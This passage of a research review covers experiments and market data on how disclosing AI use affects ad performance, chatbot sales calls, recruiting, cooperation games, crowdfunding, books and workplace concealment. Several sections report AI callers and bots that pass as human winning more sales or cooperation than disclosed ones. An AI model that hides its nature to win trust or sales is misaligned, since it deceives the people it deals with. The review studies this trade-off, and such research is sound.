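| Text throughout | 49% | 69% | 49% |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 56% | 44% |

TV Technology's *Study* reported no statistically significant differences in how well the advertisements performed, but with about 180 people per group, the experiment could easily miss a difference of up to ten percentage points. The icon group scored seven points lower than the control group on both liking and brand attitude, which could be chance or a real loss.

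The labels also informed few people. Even continuous text raised awareness of AI by only 13 percentage points. If learning about the AI made people 20 points less likely to feel positive about the brand, continuous text would lower the overall share who felt positive by only 2.6 points (0.13 × 20), far too little for this experiment to detect. The results are therefore more useful for telling advertisers what effect a small label will have than for showing how people react to AI.

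Participants liked the icon best of all the labels, but it raised awareness by only two points. This creates another problem for regulators: if advertisers could choose their own label, they could satisfy both the rule and their customers' stated preferences while telling almost nobody about the AI.

*The Drum*, a marketing magazine, tested labelled and unlabelled AI advertisements on about 1,500 consumers, using an emotional-response scale from System1, a company that tests advertisements. Rewarx's *AI Disclosure Labels Don't Hurt Ad Performance*, a vendor's blog post, reports a score of 1.20 for the labelled advertisements. It gives two different scores for the unlabelled ones, 1.18 and 1.04, so the benefit of the label could be negligible or substantial. It is also unclear who paid for the test.

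The largest claimed benefit comes from a 2024 study by Yahoo, which sells advertising space, and Publicis Media, which buys it for clients. Adweek reports that one in four of the 1,200 American consumers noticed the AI disclosures, and that noticing them increased the advertisements' appeal by 47% and trust in the brand by 96%. If these figures compare people who noticed the disclosures with people who didn't, they may not reliably measure the disclosures' effect, because people who already like a brand may look at its advertisements more closely.

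All three tests measured reactions such as liking, recall and trust. People could like a labelled advertisement as much as an unlabelled one and still click on it less or buy less of the product.

### Food, handmade goods and practical products

The penalty may depend on why people want a product. Marketing researchers distinguish between products people buy to do a job and products they buy for pleasure. Castelo and colleagues, in earlier work cited by He and colleagues, found more algorithm aversion in subjective tasks than in objective ones. An AI label might therefore hurt an advertisement for chocolate more than one for a printer.

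*AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes research by Han Chen, Shuaifang Liu and their co-authors. People who saw a food image labelled as AI-generated were less willing to buy the food than people who saw an image without that label. They also thought the image was less authentic, assumed less effort had gone into it and expected the food to taste worse.

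The reaction to AI labels may be partly a reasonable inference. A photograph is some evidence that a restaurant can make the dish, while a generated image shows only that someone described it. The label takes away less information when the product is a bottle of shampoo, because a photograph wouldn't show the contents either.

The penalty for food was larger when the price premium was higher. Customers may pay extra partly for care and craft, and a label that suggests little effort weakens that reason to pay. But participants in all three experiments responded to imagined situations, so the effect on actual restaurant orders could be smaller.

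Other evidence suggests that craft matters. MediaCat UK's *AI disclosure* reports a meta-analysis in which the loss of clicks was greater for handmade products and smaller when an advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines. A company that sells efficiency can present its use of AI as part of the product, which is harder for a seller of handmade goods.

The article reports that click-through rates fell by an average of 2.23 percentage points, which is hard to interpret without a starting rate. A fall of that size would remove about 60% of the clicks on the human-made beauty banners, which had a rate of 3.73%. It would be impossible on Taboola, where the average rate was 0.71%.

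Advertisers may be able to reduce the penalty by explaining what the AI did. MediaCat UK also describes a small pilot study in which people aged 18 to 30 put more trust in video advertisements "created with AI assistance and human supervision". Le (2026) found that people rated AI-generated advertisements more favourably when they thought the advertisement explained the AI's role clearly. But this finding relies on people's own perception of clarity, and someone who likes an advertisement may also judge its explanation more generously. Readers of short stories marked down human–AI collaborations about as much as work by AI alone, so mentioning human involvement may not be enough.

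The type of product can't explain all the differences between these experiments. Shampoo and cosmetics are both personal-care products, but an AI label raised clicks on one and lowered them on the other. The experiments also differed in country, year, wording and what a click meant. A better test would put the same label on advertisements for practical and pleasure-giving products on one platform and count sales. If such a test confirmed the food results, sellers of expensive, pleasure-giving goods would have the strongest reason to conceal AI use, and their customers might care most about knowing whether AI was used.

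## Experiments with chatbots and voice agents that reveal or hide what they are

People easily miss an AI label on an advertisement, but they notice when a caller opens by saying it is a machine, and they can react at once by hanging up or treating the caller differently. In experiments on identity disclosure, the resulting loss ranges from undetectable to four-fifths of sales.

### Loan calls in 2019

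The largest loss occurred in a Chinese lender's sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a scripted call from a chatbot or a human worker. The calls offered a loan renewal on promotional terms available for 24 hours, according to a student's reanalysis of the data (Sisodiya, 2025, *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset*).

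The experiment had six groups. Proficient salespeople called one group and inexperienced salespeople called another. The chatbot called the other four, and identified itself before the conversation in one group, after the conversation in another, after the customer's decision in a third, and not at all in the fourth.

Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as much as the proficient workers and about four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to roughly the level of an inexperienced worker.

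Hang-ups could explain much of the fall, because a customer who hangs up never hears the offer. A sale requires the customer to stay on the line and then to accept:

purchase rate = share who stay × share of those who accept

If disclosure hypothetically halved both the share of customers who stayed on the line and the share of those who then bought, purchases would fall by 75%. Disclosure made the calls much shorter, but Luo and colleagues still found the fall in purchases after allowing for hang-ups and unanswered calls, which suggests that people who stayed on the line also bought less. Customers were curt with the disclosed chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. In the Fox School of Business's *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), Luo puts this down to a general wariness of robots.

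The loss was smaller when the chatbot identified itself later. However, disclosure after the customer has decided has the same effect on the sale as concealment, because the customer didn't know about the chatbot when deciding. Disclosure between the conversation and the decision still lets the customer refuse, but only after hearing the whole offer from what seemed to be a person.

Customers who had used AI before also reacted less strongly. The researchers did not assign that experience at random, and people who try new technology may be more relaxed about machines anyway. If the experience itself softened the reaction, the penalty should have shrunk since 2019, because far more people have used AI since then.

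There are other reasons not to apply the 79.7% figure to a voice agent today. The 2019 chatbot followed a script, and few customers are likely to have spoken to a machine that sounded human before. They may have taken its disclosure mainly as a sign of an automated sales call, which many people hang up on by habit. A newer agent can answer unexpected questions, so a sceptical customer who stays on the line has more chance to change their mind. The figure also comes from one lender selling one product.

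### Calls to truck drivers

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan found a much smaller loss when a chatbot offered people work. YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, used a voice chatbot to call 11,000 drivers and ask whether they could take a load on a particular route. A person later discussed the price with interested drivers.

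The paper appeared in a 2026 issue of *Management Science*, but the calls took place in 2022 at the latest, before the current generation of voice agents. Xu, Dai and Yan's online appendix includes follow-up records that end on 14 December 2022, by which time the platform had adopted the paper's recommendations.

In the control group, the chatbot introduced itself as the company's dispatcher. In another group, it first said it was the company's "AI customer service". The researchers also tested speech that sounded more human, with interjections such as "well" and filler words such as "um". The table gives differences from the control group in percentage points, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

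| Version of the chatbot | Drivers who responded | Drivers who intended to accept the order |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1* | +0.8 |
| Interjections | +5.6* | +10.1* |
| Filler words | +7.3* | +19.7* |
| Interjections and filler words | +7.3* | +13.3* |
| Interjections, filler words and disclosure | +1.8 | +15.0* |

Disclosure lowered the response rate by 11.1 percentage points from about 85%, a relative fall of 13%, though the paper's abstract describes it as a reduction of about 11%. The second column, which shows whether drivers intended to accept the order, matters more to the platform. About 35% of drivers in the control group intended to accept, and disclosure did not detectably change this. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 4.0, which rules out losing more than about 7% of the interested drivers. Most of the drivers who dropped out on hearing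 about the AI would probably have turned the load down anyway.

The wording of the disclosure makes the size of its effect harder to interpret. The Chinese phrase literally means "intelligent customer service", and the chatbot then called itself the dispatcher, so some drivers may not have realised they were talking to a machine. Others may have hung up because "customer service" in the first sentence sounded like marketing. These two problems would bias the estimate in opposite directions.

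UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, a 2023 article about the research, reports that human-like speech increased drivers' intention to accept an order about equally with or without disclosure. But disclosure still lowered response to the human-sounding chatbot by about 5.5 points, which left it roughly level with the plain-speaking chatbot that had disclosed nothing. A company that discloses can therefore use human-like speech to recover what it loses, but a competitor that uses the same speech without disclosing can reach more drivers.

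The gains seem to have lasted after the platform adopted the human-like speech. Among 572 drivers the chatbot called both before and after the change, response rose by 6.8 points and intention to accept by 12.4. There was no comparison group, so some of the increase may reflect other changes at the fast-growing company.

### Feedback for employees

Unlike the two telephone experiments, *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) used false labels. In it, 265 employees of a large financial services company received feedback on their work from either an AI or a human manager. The company then told each employee, truthfully or not, which had provided it.

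Employees who received the AI's feedback performed 12.9% better than those who received a manager's. The AI pointed out more mistakes and suggested more ways to correct each one. But employees who believed their feedback came from an AI performed 5.4% worse than those who believed it came from a manager, whichever had provided it.

If the two effects multiply, as in the greeting-card example, a company that openly replaces managers' feedback with an AI's gains about 6.8% (1.129 × 0.946 = 1.068). Disclosure removes nearly half of the possible gain but doesn't make the AI a bad investment. Part of the 5.4% may reflect a benefit from labeling feedback as human rather than a penalty for disclosing AI.

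Employees who thought an AI had assessed them trusted the feedback less and worried more about being replaced. The loss was smaller among people who had been at the company longer, whom Tong and colleagues expected to feel more secure because of their contacts and standing. The researchers suggest giving AI feedback to long-serving staff and human feedback to newcomers. If fear of replacement causes part of the penalty, better feedback won't remove that part, and might make it worse by showing how capable the AI is.

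### A game of trust with a cloned voice

Schanke, Burtch and Ray, in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (2022), found no disclosure penalty among 1,118 people in the United States and Canada. They measured trust by whether participants chose to enter a one-off game with a partner. The partner could then keep the money and leave them with nothing, or roll a die that gave both players a five-in-six chance of a payoff. The partner was always an AI that rolled the die, but only some participants knew it was an AI before choosing.

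About 75% entered whether or not the researchers had disclosed the AI. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly five percentage points either way, so disclosure may have carried a small penalty, but not a collapse like the one in the loan calls.

Some participants heard a message from their partner in a computer voice, and Schanke and colleagues suggest that these voices were rough enough to reveal that the partner was a machine. People would then have learned little from the disclosure. This can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the participants received no message. Many of them may have assumed that an anonymous partner in an online experiment was a computer.

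The highest rate of entry, 89.5%, came from people who knew their partner was an AI and heard it speak in a copy of their own voice, which software had made from a consent statement they read over the telephone. That rate was significantly higher than the rate for a standard computer voice, with or without disclosure. As with the truck drivers, the design of the voice affected people more than knowing it was artificial. But the AI always behaved in the same way, so the cloned voice gave people no better reason to trust it.

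### Job interviews

The largest recent experiment used an AI that always identified itself. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned about 67,000 of the 70,884 applications they studied to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

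The agent, Anna AI, told applicants at the start of the call that it was artificial. It also told them that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the hiring decision, so applicants who distrust a machine's judgement had less to fear than the term "AI interview" might suggest.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
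| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

AI interviews covered more topics on average (6.8 compared with 5.5), which gave recruiters more to judge. The extra offers don't seem to have gone to worse candidates, since the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* reports no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

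These gains are net effects, like the sales of labelled cards compared with human-made ones. No group spoke to an AI that hid what it was, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of disclosure. A rough estimate is possible because 5% of the AI's interviews ended when the applicant did not want to talk to a machine. If those applicants would otherwise have received offers at the same rate as everyone else, the AI's offer rate would have been about 10.2% instead of 9.73%. However, some of them would have recognised the AI without being told, and other applicants may have stayed on the line but answered less fully because of the disclosure.

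Applicants who stayed rated the AI interview as less natural than one with a person, but were about as likely to recommend the company to a friend. A smaller share reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.3% compared with 6.0%), but these figures come from a survey that only 14% of those invited completed. Of those offered a job, 92.1% accepted after an AI interview and 93.6% after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance.

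### Why most applicants chose the AI

When applicants could choose between an AI and a recruiter, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. This is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of talking to machines, but it doesn't show that applicants would prefer an AI if everything else were equal, because the AI was available at any hour, including right after the invitation arrived. Among people who applied remotely and were eventually hired, the average time from application to interview was 0.56 days with the AI and 1.93 days with a recruiter.

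The way the company offered the choice may also have favoured the AI. If remote applicants did not reply in time, the AI rang them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted, so they chose while already on the phone with the AI.

Applicants probably had reasons besides convenience for choosing the AI. Among those who had already travelled to a recruitment centre, 69% chose it, compared with 82% of remote applicants. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* also mentions fairness and a more standard interview as possible attractions. Even among survey respondents who had a choice and expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% picked the AI.

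The AI interview was faster but did not lead to a faster hiring decision. Recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted themselves. Among applicants who were hired, the median wait from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after a human one. Applicants who chose the AI to save time may not have expected the longer wait.

Applicants' choices may also indicate their ability. Those who picked the AI scored slightly lower on the company's tests, with 3.14 out of 6 for language compared with 3.37 for those who picked a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up research by Jabarian and Reshidi that models employers using the choice as evidence of ability. In their model, employers hire more accurately and strong applicants benefit, but weaker applicants do worse than under random assignment.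 Choosing a disclosed AI could then penalize the applicant instead of the company.

### Cooperation games with true and false labels

Cooperation games test whether people will give something up for a partner they believe to be a machine, whereas applicants in an interview are trying to help themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, they each get three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets five points and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Repeating the game makes cooperation easier to sustain, because each player can respond to what the other did before.

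In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds. About half played with a person and half with a learning algorithm. In each group, some participants knew which kind of partner they had and others were misinformed about it.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the algorithm and 41% with a human, but believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. A bot that passed as human won more cooperation than real people did, and disclosure eliminated this advantage. The disclosed bot caught up with human pairs only late in the game, because cooperation between people had declined by then.

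Labeling the partner as a human or a bot did not significantly affect people's first move. By the second round, the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high with a supposed human as with a supposed bot, even after Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accounted for what the partner had done in the first round. People seem to have been about as willing to start cooperating with a supposed bot as with a supposed human, but less willing to continue.

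The algorithm's behaviour may have widened the gap. It first aims for the payoff from mutual cooperation, but lowers its target when its partner defects and then becomes less likely to seek cooperation. Disclosed bots met more defection and lowered their targets further. Some of the later loss may therefore come from the bot adapting to distrust, in which case an algorithm that lowered its target more slowly would lose less.

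The researchers also told 190 participants who knew they were playing a bot that people do better when they treat the bot as if it were human, but this did not change how they played. The advice gave them a financial reason to cooperate, so either they did not believe it or their reluctance had little to do with money.

Later two-player experiments mostly had similar results. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), Jiang, Yang and colleagues had 30 people play the same GPT-4 Turbo agent three times, describing it once as a person, once as an AI that followed fixed rules and once as a language model. The description significantly affected most measures of cooperation. The sample is small, and participants who met all three descriptions could easily have guessed what the experiment was about. But researchers have generally found that people cooperate less with AI partners, a pattern that Makovi and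 colleagues formalised in 2025 as the "machine penalty".

### Groups with pooled feedback

The machine penalty did not appear in a group game reported by Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. They put 236 people into groups of three humans and one bot, which they described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four:

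payoff = 100 − own contribution + (1.5 × total contributions) / 4

Each contributed token returns only 0.375 tokens to the contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 150 tokens.

Contributions did not differ significantly between the two labels, and an equivalence test put any difference within five tokens. Mutzner and colleagues chose the five-token limit after registering their plan. The result did not depend on the 19% of participants who doubted what they had heard about their group.

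The label probably made little difference because players saw only the group's total. Anyone who wanted to give less to an AI also had to give less to two people. The fourth player's behaviour made little difference either, even though some bots contributed everything in every round and others nothing, so people had little reason to respond to its label.

The result is also compatible with a penalty as large as the one in the two-player game, because the AI was only one of each person's three partners. If people contributed the average of what they would give each partner, giving the AI ten fewer tokens would lower their contribution by about 3.3 tokens. The experiment rules out only effects larger than about four tokens.

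### When disclosure costs a lot, a little or nothing

Together, these studies suggest when a penalty is likely, although they differ in country, year and technology, and no single experiment varied the conditions that seem to matter. The loan calls combined several unfavourable conditions: customers had not asked for the call, could hang up without losing anything, and had to trust the caller before committing to a loan. Truck drivers could hang up just as easily, but the call offered some of them work, and disclosure did not measurably reduce the number who wanted it. Job applicants had asked for the interview and would lose a chance of employment if they left.

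A sense of obligation may matter as much as self-interest. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people break promises to a computer more readily than promises to a person. This would help explain why cooperation suffers in the prisoner's dilemma, where the player has to forgo a gain for the partner's benefit. It may also explain why *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found AI callers much less effective than people at getting borrowers to repay. Having human callers take over after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later these borrowers had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that the caller was a machine, so the AI may also have been worse at the job.

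Disclosure should bring little penalty when people already suspect an AI, as participants in the cloned-voice game may have, or when they can't treat the AI differently from the people around it. Even when the penalty is real, the benefits of using AI can outweigh it if the AI does the job well enough, as it did with employee feedback.

The gain from concealment varies just as widely. Based on the 2019 figures, the lender's chatbot would sell about five times as much if it didn't disclose that it was a chatbot as it would if it disclosed this at the start. The recruitment company's AI outperformed human interviewers even though it identified itself as AI. A rough estimate based on the applicants who refused to talk to it suggests that hiding its identity would have raised job offers by only about another 5%.

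## Markets, surveys and counts of undisclosed AI use

Sellers, workers and authors usually decide for themselves whether to disclose AI use, except in experiments. Their choices and their customers' reactions show whether the penalty matters in practice, but this evidence is harder to interpret than an experiment because people who disclose may differ in many other ways from people who don't.

### A disclosure rule on Kickstarter

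On 29 August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to state whether and how they used AI to develop, design or promote their projects. The answers appear in a "Use of AI" section on the project's page. Kickstarter can suspend projects that don't disclose AI use properly, and its reviewers can ask for evidence when the use of AI is unclear.

Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, used this rule to estimate what disclosure costs creators. They collected 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024, and sorted them by whether the title or description contained any of 132 AI-related terms. They then compared how funding changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences:

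effect = (AI projects after − AI projects before) − (other projects after − other projects before)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all projects equally, such as a general fall in crowdfunding. By this measure, AI projects raised 39.8% less money after the rule (95% confidence interval roughly 28% to 50%) and attracted 23.9% fewer backers. Kickstarter pays creators only if they reach their funding goal, and the share of AI projects that did so fell by 5.7 percentage points relative to other projects.

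Wang and Liang estimated the 39.8% from the logarithm of each project's total, so it is not a fall in the total money raised. They added a dollar to each total so that they could include projects that raised nothing. On this scale, getting nothing instead of $100 counts about as much as getting $10,000 instead of $1 million, so projects that raised very little have a large influence on the estimate.

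### What could bias the Kickstarter estimate

Wang and Liang present the 39.8% as the effect of mandatory disclosure, but many projects in their AI group disclosed nothing. About 15% of all projects contained an AI term, but only 5.9% of those that ended after the rule had an AI disclosure. If AI terms were equally common before and after the rule, about two in five AI projects disclosed.

The AI group also leaves out the creators who matter most for a study of concealment. If a creator used AI art before the rule and never mentioned it, the project's description would probably have contained no AI term, so the researchers would have put the project in the comparison group. The AI group would include a gadget advertised as running ChatGPT, even though its backers had always known about the AI.

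The timing is another problem, because the rule arrived while chatbots and image generators were spreading quickly. If these tools brought many hastily made projects to Kickstarter, average funding for AI projects would have fallen even without the rule. Funding for the two groups moved in parallel during the year before the rule, which is evidence against a longer trend but can't exclude a change that began around when the rule did. Some backers may also have moved their money from AI projects to other ones, which would widen the gap between the groups by more than the AI projects lost.

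In a second analysis, Wang and Liang matched each project that disclosed AI use with a similar project from before the rule, and did the same for projects without a disclosure. Disclosing projects raised about 63% less money and had 47% fewer backers. But the earlier projects had not necessarily used AI, so this gap may include an effect of quality as well as a disclosure penalty.

Concealment could also bias the result. Wang and Liang argue that creators who break the rule make the estimate too small, because their AI projects end up in the comparison group. However, the estimate could be too large if creators with strong projects are more likely to conceal AI use, because the projects that disclose it would then be weaker on average. Disclosure probably did cost creators money, but these data don't reliably show how much.

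### Wording that softened or worsened the loss

Wang and Liang had an AI model classify the disclosures by how much AI had contributed and how the creator described its use. They also ran four small online experiments in which people read alternative versions of a real disclosure. The table gives both sets of results.

| Feature of the disclosure | Money raised, compared with disclosures without it | Willingness to pledge without and with it (1–7) |
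|---|---|---|
| AI produced most of the main output | about 55% less | 4.6 and 1.9 |
| Specific explanation of what the AI did | about double | 3.2 and 4.8 |
| Personal, candid tone | about double | 2.7 and 4.3 |
| Very enthusiastic tone | about 40% less | 4.6 and 3.2 |

Participants thought a creator much less competent when AI had done most of the work (2.6 out of 7, compared with 5.8). Enthusiasm backfired because it made them suspect "AI washing", or exaggerating AI's contribution to impress people.

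The funding figures are only correlations, since someone who explains their use of AI clearly may also run a better campaign. They changed little when Wang and Liang controlled for the style of the whole project description, and the experiments found effects in the same direction. But the experiments included only 266 people after exclusions, and none saw a project without a disclosure, so the results can't show that good wording removes the penalty. Softer wording did not remove it in Schilke and Reimann's experiments on trust.

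Because backers react strongly to how much AI a project uses, creators also have a reason to understate it. A creator who admits to using AI for "some background images" formally follows the rule, and backers can't easily check whether the description is accurate.

### Suspicion in Amazon book reviews

Amazon asks its self-publishing authors whether their books contain AI-generated content, but as of early 2026 it did not show buyers the answers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines what readers conclude without a label, using 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories, collected in February and March 2026. An AI model scored each review for signs that the reviewer suspected AI authorship.

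Thirty-eight reviews, or 4.4%, were flagged, though two of these did not mention AI authorship. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and below 6% in every other category. The sample over-represents harsh reviews and those that other customers found helpful, so suspicion is probably rarer among readers in general.

Some reviewers had concrete grounds for suspecting AI. One wrote that the author of a gardening guide did not exist and that the photographs showed the wrong plants. Others seem to have used "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing, including two who accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Reviewers who complained strongly of shallow content were more likely to also blame AI if the book was about AI or machine learning (13.0% of such reviews) than if it was about a non-technical subject (4.4%).

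Reviewers who suspected AI use were more likely to give one star than other critical reviewers (68.4% compared with 50.1%). They also complained more about shallow content and poor presentation, so a bad book may have caused both the low rating and the suspicion. Books that attracted suspicion ranked no worse on their bestseller lists than the others. The most suspected book, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, although half of the critical reviews in the sample said or implied that AI had written it. However, the study included only bestsellers, so it would miss any book that suspicion had kept off the lists.

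### Novels with undisclosed AI text

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14,419 novels through an AI detector and matched them with Amazon sales records. Nearly all were self-published genre fiction, such as romance and fantasy, released between January 2023 and March 2026. None of the books included a statement to readers about whether it contained AI text.

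The detector flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20% of the books. These books made up 12.1% of sales within 90 days of release, so on average each sold about half as many copies as a book with no detected AI text. The difference can't be a disclosure penalty, because nobody had disclosed using AI. The flagged books may have been worse or had less marketing, or some buyers may have guessed that they contained AI text.

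Selling AI text without disclosure can still pay well. The share of sales going to books with substantial AI text rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies in its first year, for which readers paid $643,000. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that non-disclosure may help these books compete, but they can't test this with their data because no book in the sample was labeled as containing AI text.

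The true share of AI books may be higher. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, leading detectors catch 97% of the literary prose a model writes from an ordinary prompt, but only 3% of what it writes after further training on a particular author's work.

### AI music on Deezer

The streaming service Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Deezer (2026) reports that it receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams.

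Deezer excludes the tracks it labels as AI-made from its recommendations. People hear much of their music through recommendations, so these tracks would get a low share of streams even if listeners didn't care whether music was AI-made. The streaming figures therefore can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the exclusion.

The two percentages also have different bases, since the upload figure covers one day's new tracks and the streaming figure covers everything people play, including decades of well-known songs. New tracks by unknown human musicians also get few streams. It would be fairer to compare AI tracks with human tracks by equally unknown artists, uploaded on the same day and recommended equally often.

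Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, usually meaning that someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If that rate still applied, real listeners would account for only about 0.15–0.45 percentage points of the 1–3%. But fraud also helps explain the number of uploads, because many uploaders may never have wanted an audience.

### Disclosure in scientific papers

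Many journals and conferences ask authors to disclose AI use, so researchers can compare the number of disclosures with estimates of actual use. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) counts 1,551 articles with a visible disclosure among about 2.6 million from 2024 in the Web of Science database. It estimates that AI had some part in more than 10% of these articles, or at least 260,000. On these figures, at most 0.6% of the articles written with help from AI disclosed it.

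The search can only find disclosures that are accessible and worded in a recognisable way, so the true rate is higher. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites estimates that in 2024 AI had modified 17.5% of computer science preprints but only 5% of mathematics preprints. These estimates are uncertain too, since the methods estimate a share for a whole collection of papers and the result depends on how well they are calibrated. Even so, the number of disclosures would have to be too low by a factor of more than a hundred to match the estimated use.

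Disclosure is much more common at two recent computer science conferences with established rules. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. ICLR encouraged authors to describe AI use in a separate section, while EMNLP let them mention it in the paper or in a submission checklist. This may explain part of the difference, but AI use may also have grown between the two conferences.

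Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer science researchers to rate how necessary it is to disclose different uses of AI, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). The table compares some of their answers with what authors disclosed.

| Use of AI | Perceived need to disclose (1–5) | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
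| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing text for readability | below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclosed the uses that researchers thought least important to disclose. They may be disclosing harmless uses and concealing the rest. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* also raises this possibility. Or they may use AI to edit text far more often than to generate data. Only a measure of actual use for each task could distinguish between these explanations.

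A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee accurate disclosures either. An identical three-paragraph statement appeared in 95 ICLR submissions, and the repetition was not due to shared authors. The statement said that AI had only polished the writing and had no part in the ideas or experiments. A detector classified the statement itself as AI-generated.

### Campaign videos and mathematics papers

Disclosure of AI use was uncommon in the American election campaigns of 2026. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, according to *Fortune*'s *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The true share may be higher, since researchers can easily find a video with an AI label but may miss a convincing one without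 it. But some of the videos used AI only for a few seconds of background footage, which their makers may not have thought worth mentioning.

Mathematicians disclose more. *Quanta Magazine*, in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November 2026, compared with a handful of disclosures across all the sciences in 2024. The share of AI users who disclose is still unknown, because nobody knows how many of the other papers also relied on AI.

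Proofs most likely differ because their value depends mainly on whether they are correct. Mathematicians can check each step, and so can software if someone writes the proof in a suitable form. Disclosing AI use gives them little reason to value a correct proof less. Readers of fiction, however, seem to care whether a story expresses someone's experience, and a campaign video may lose much of its force if viewers learn that the scene never happened.

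Disclosure may also have become safer in mathematics as it became more common. When half of new papers mention AI, disclosing its use no longer singles an author out, and a suspiciously productive author who doesn't mention AI may attract more questions. Mathematicians still have reputations to protect, and they disagree about who deserves credit for AI's results. These explanations remain guesses without a measurement of the disclosure penalty for mathematics papers.

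### Employees who hide AI use

Surveys of employees give very different figures for concealment. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. TechInformed reports that 57% of employees admitted hiding their use of AI and presenting AI-generated work as their own.

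That description combines presenting AI content as one's own with hiding AI use. For Australia, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025) reports that 51% of people had "presented AI-generated content as their own". HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* gives the same percentage for workers who were not transparent about using AI or avoided revealing it. Someone who pastes an AI summary into a report has arguably presented it as their own, but they haven't necessarily hidden anything from a manager who never asked.

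Later surveys also give conflicting figures. In September 2026, Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* reported that almost one in ten British workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Three months earlier, Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reported that two-thirds of office workers secretly used banned tools. TechRadar's *Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up* reports that nearly a third of AI users hide it from their employers.

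Some of this spread must come from differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked. Office workers are more likely to use AI than workers in general, and a survey limited to AI users will show a higher rate of concealment than one that includes non-users. Using a banned tool is also different from hiding AI use, since an employee can hide their use of an approved tool or use a banned one with a manager's quiet consent.

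*Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports from the Deloitte survey that many workers are secretive about using AI because they worry that managers will think it can do their jobs. *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (Cawley, 2026) also links concealment to the fear of losing work. This risk differs from the reputational penalty that Reif and colleagues measured, because a manager could think highly of an employee who uses AI and still decide that the company needs fewer employees.

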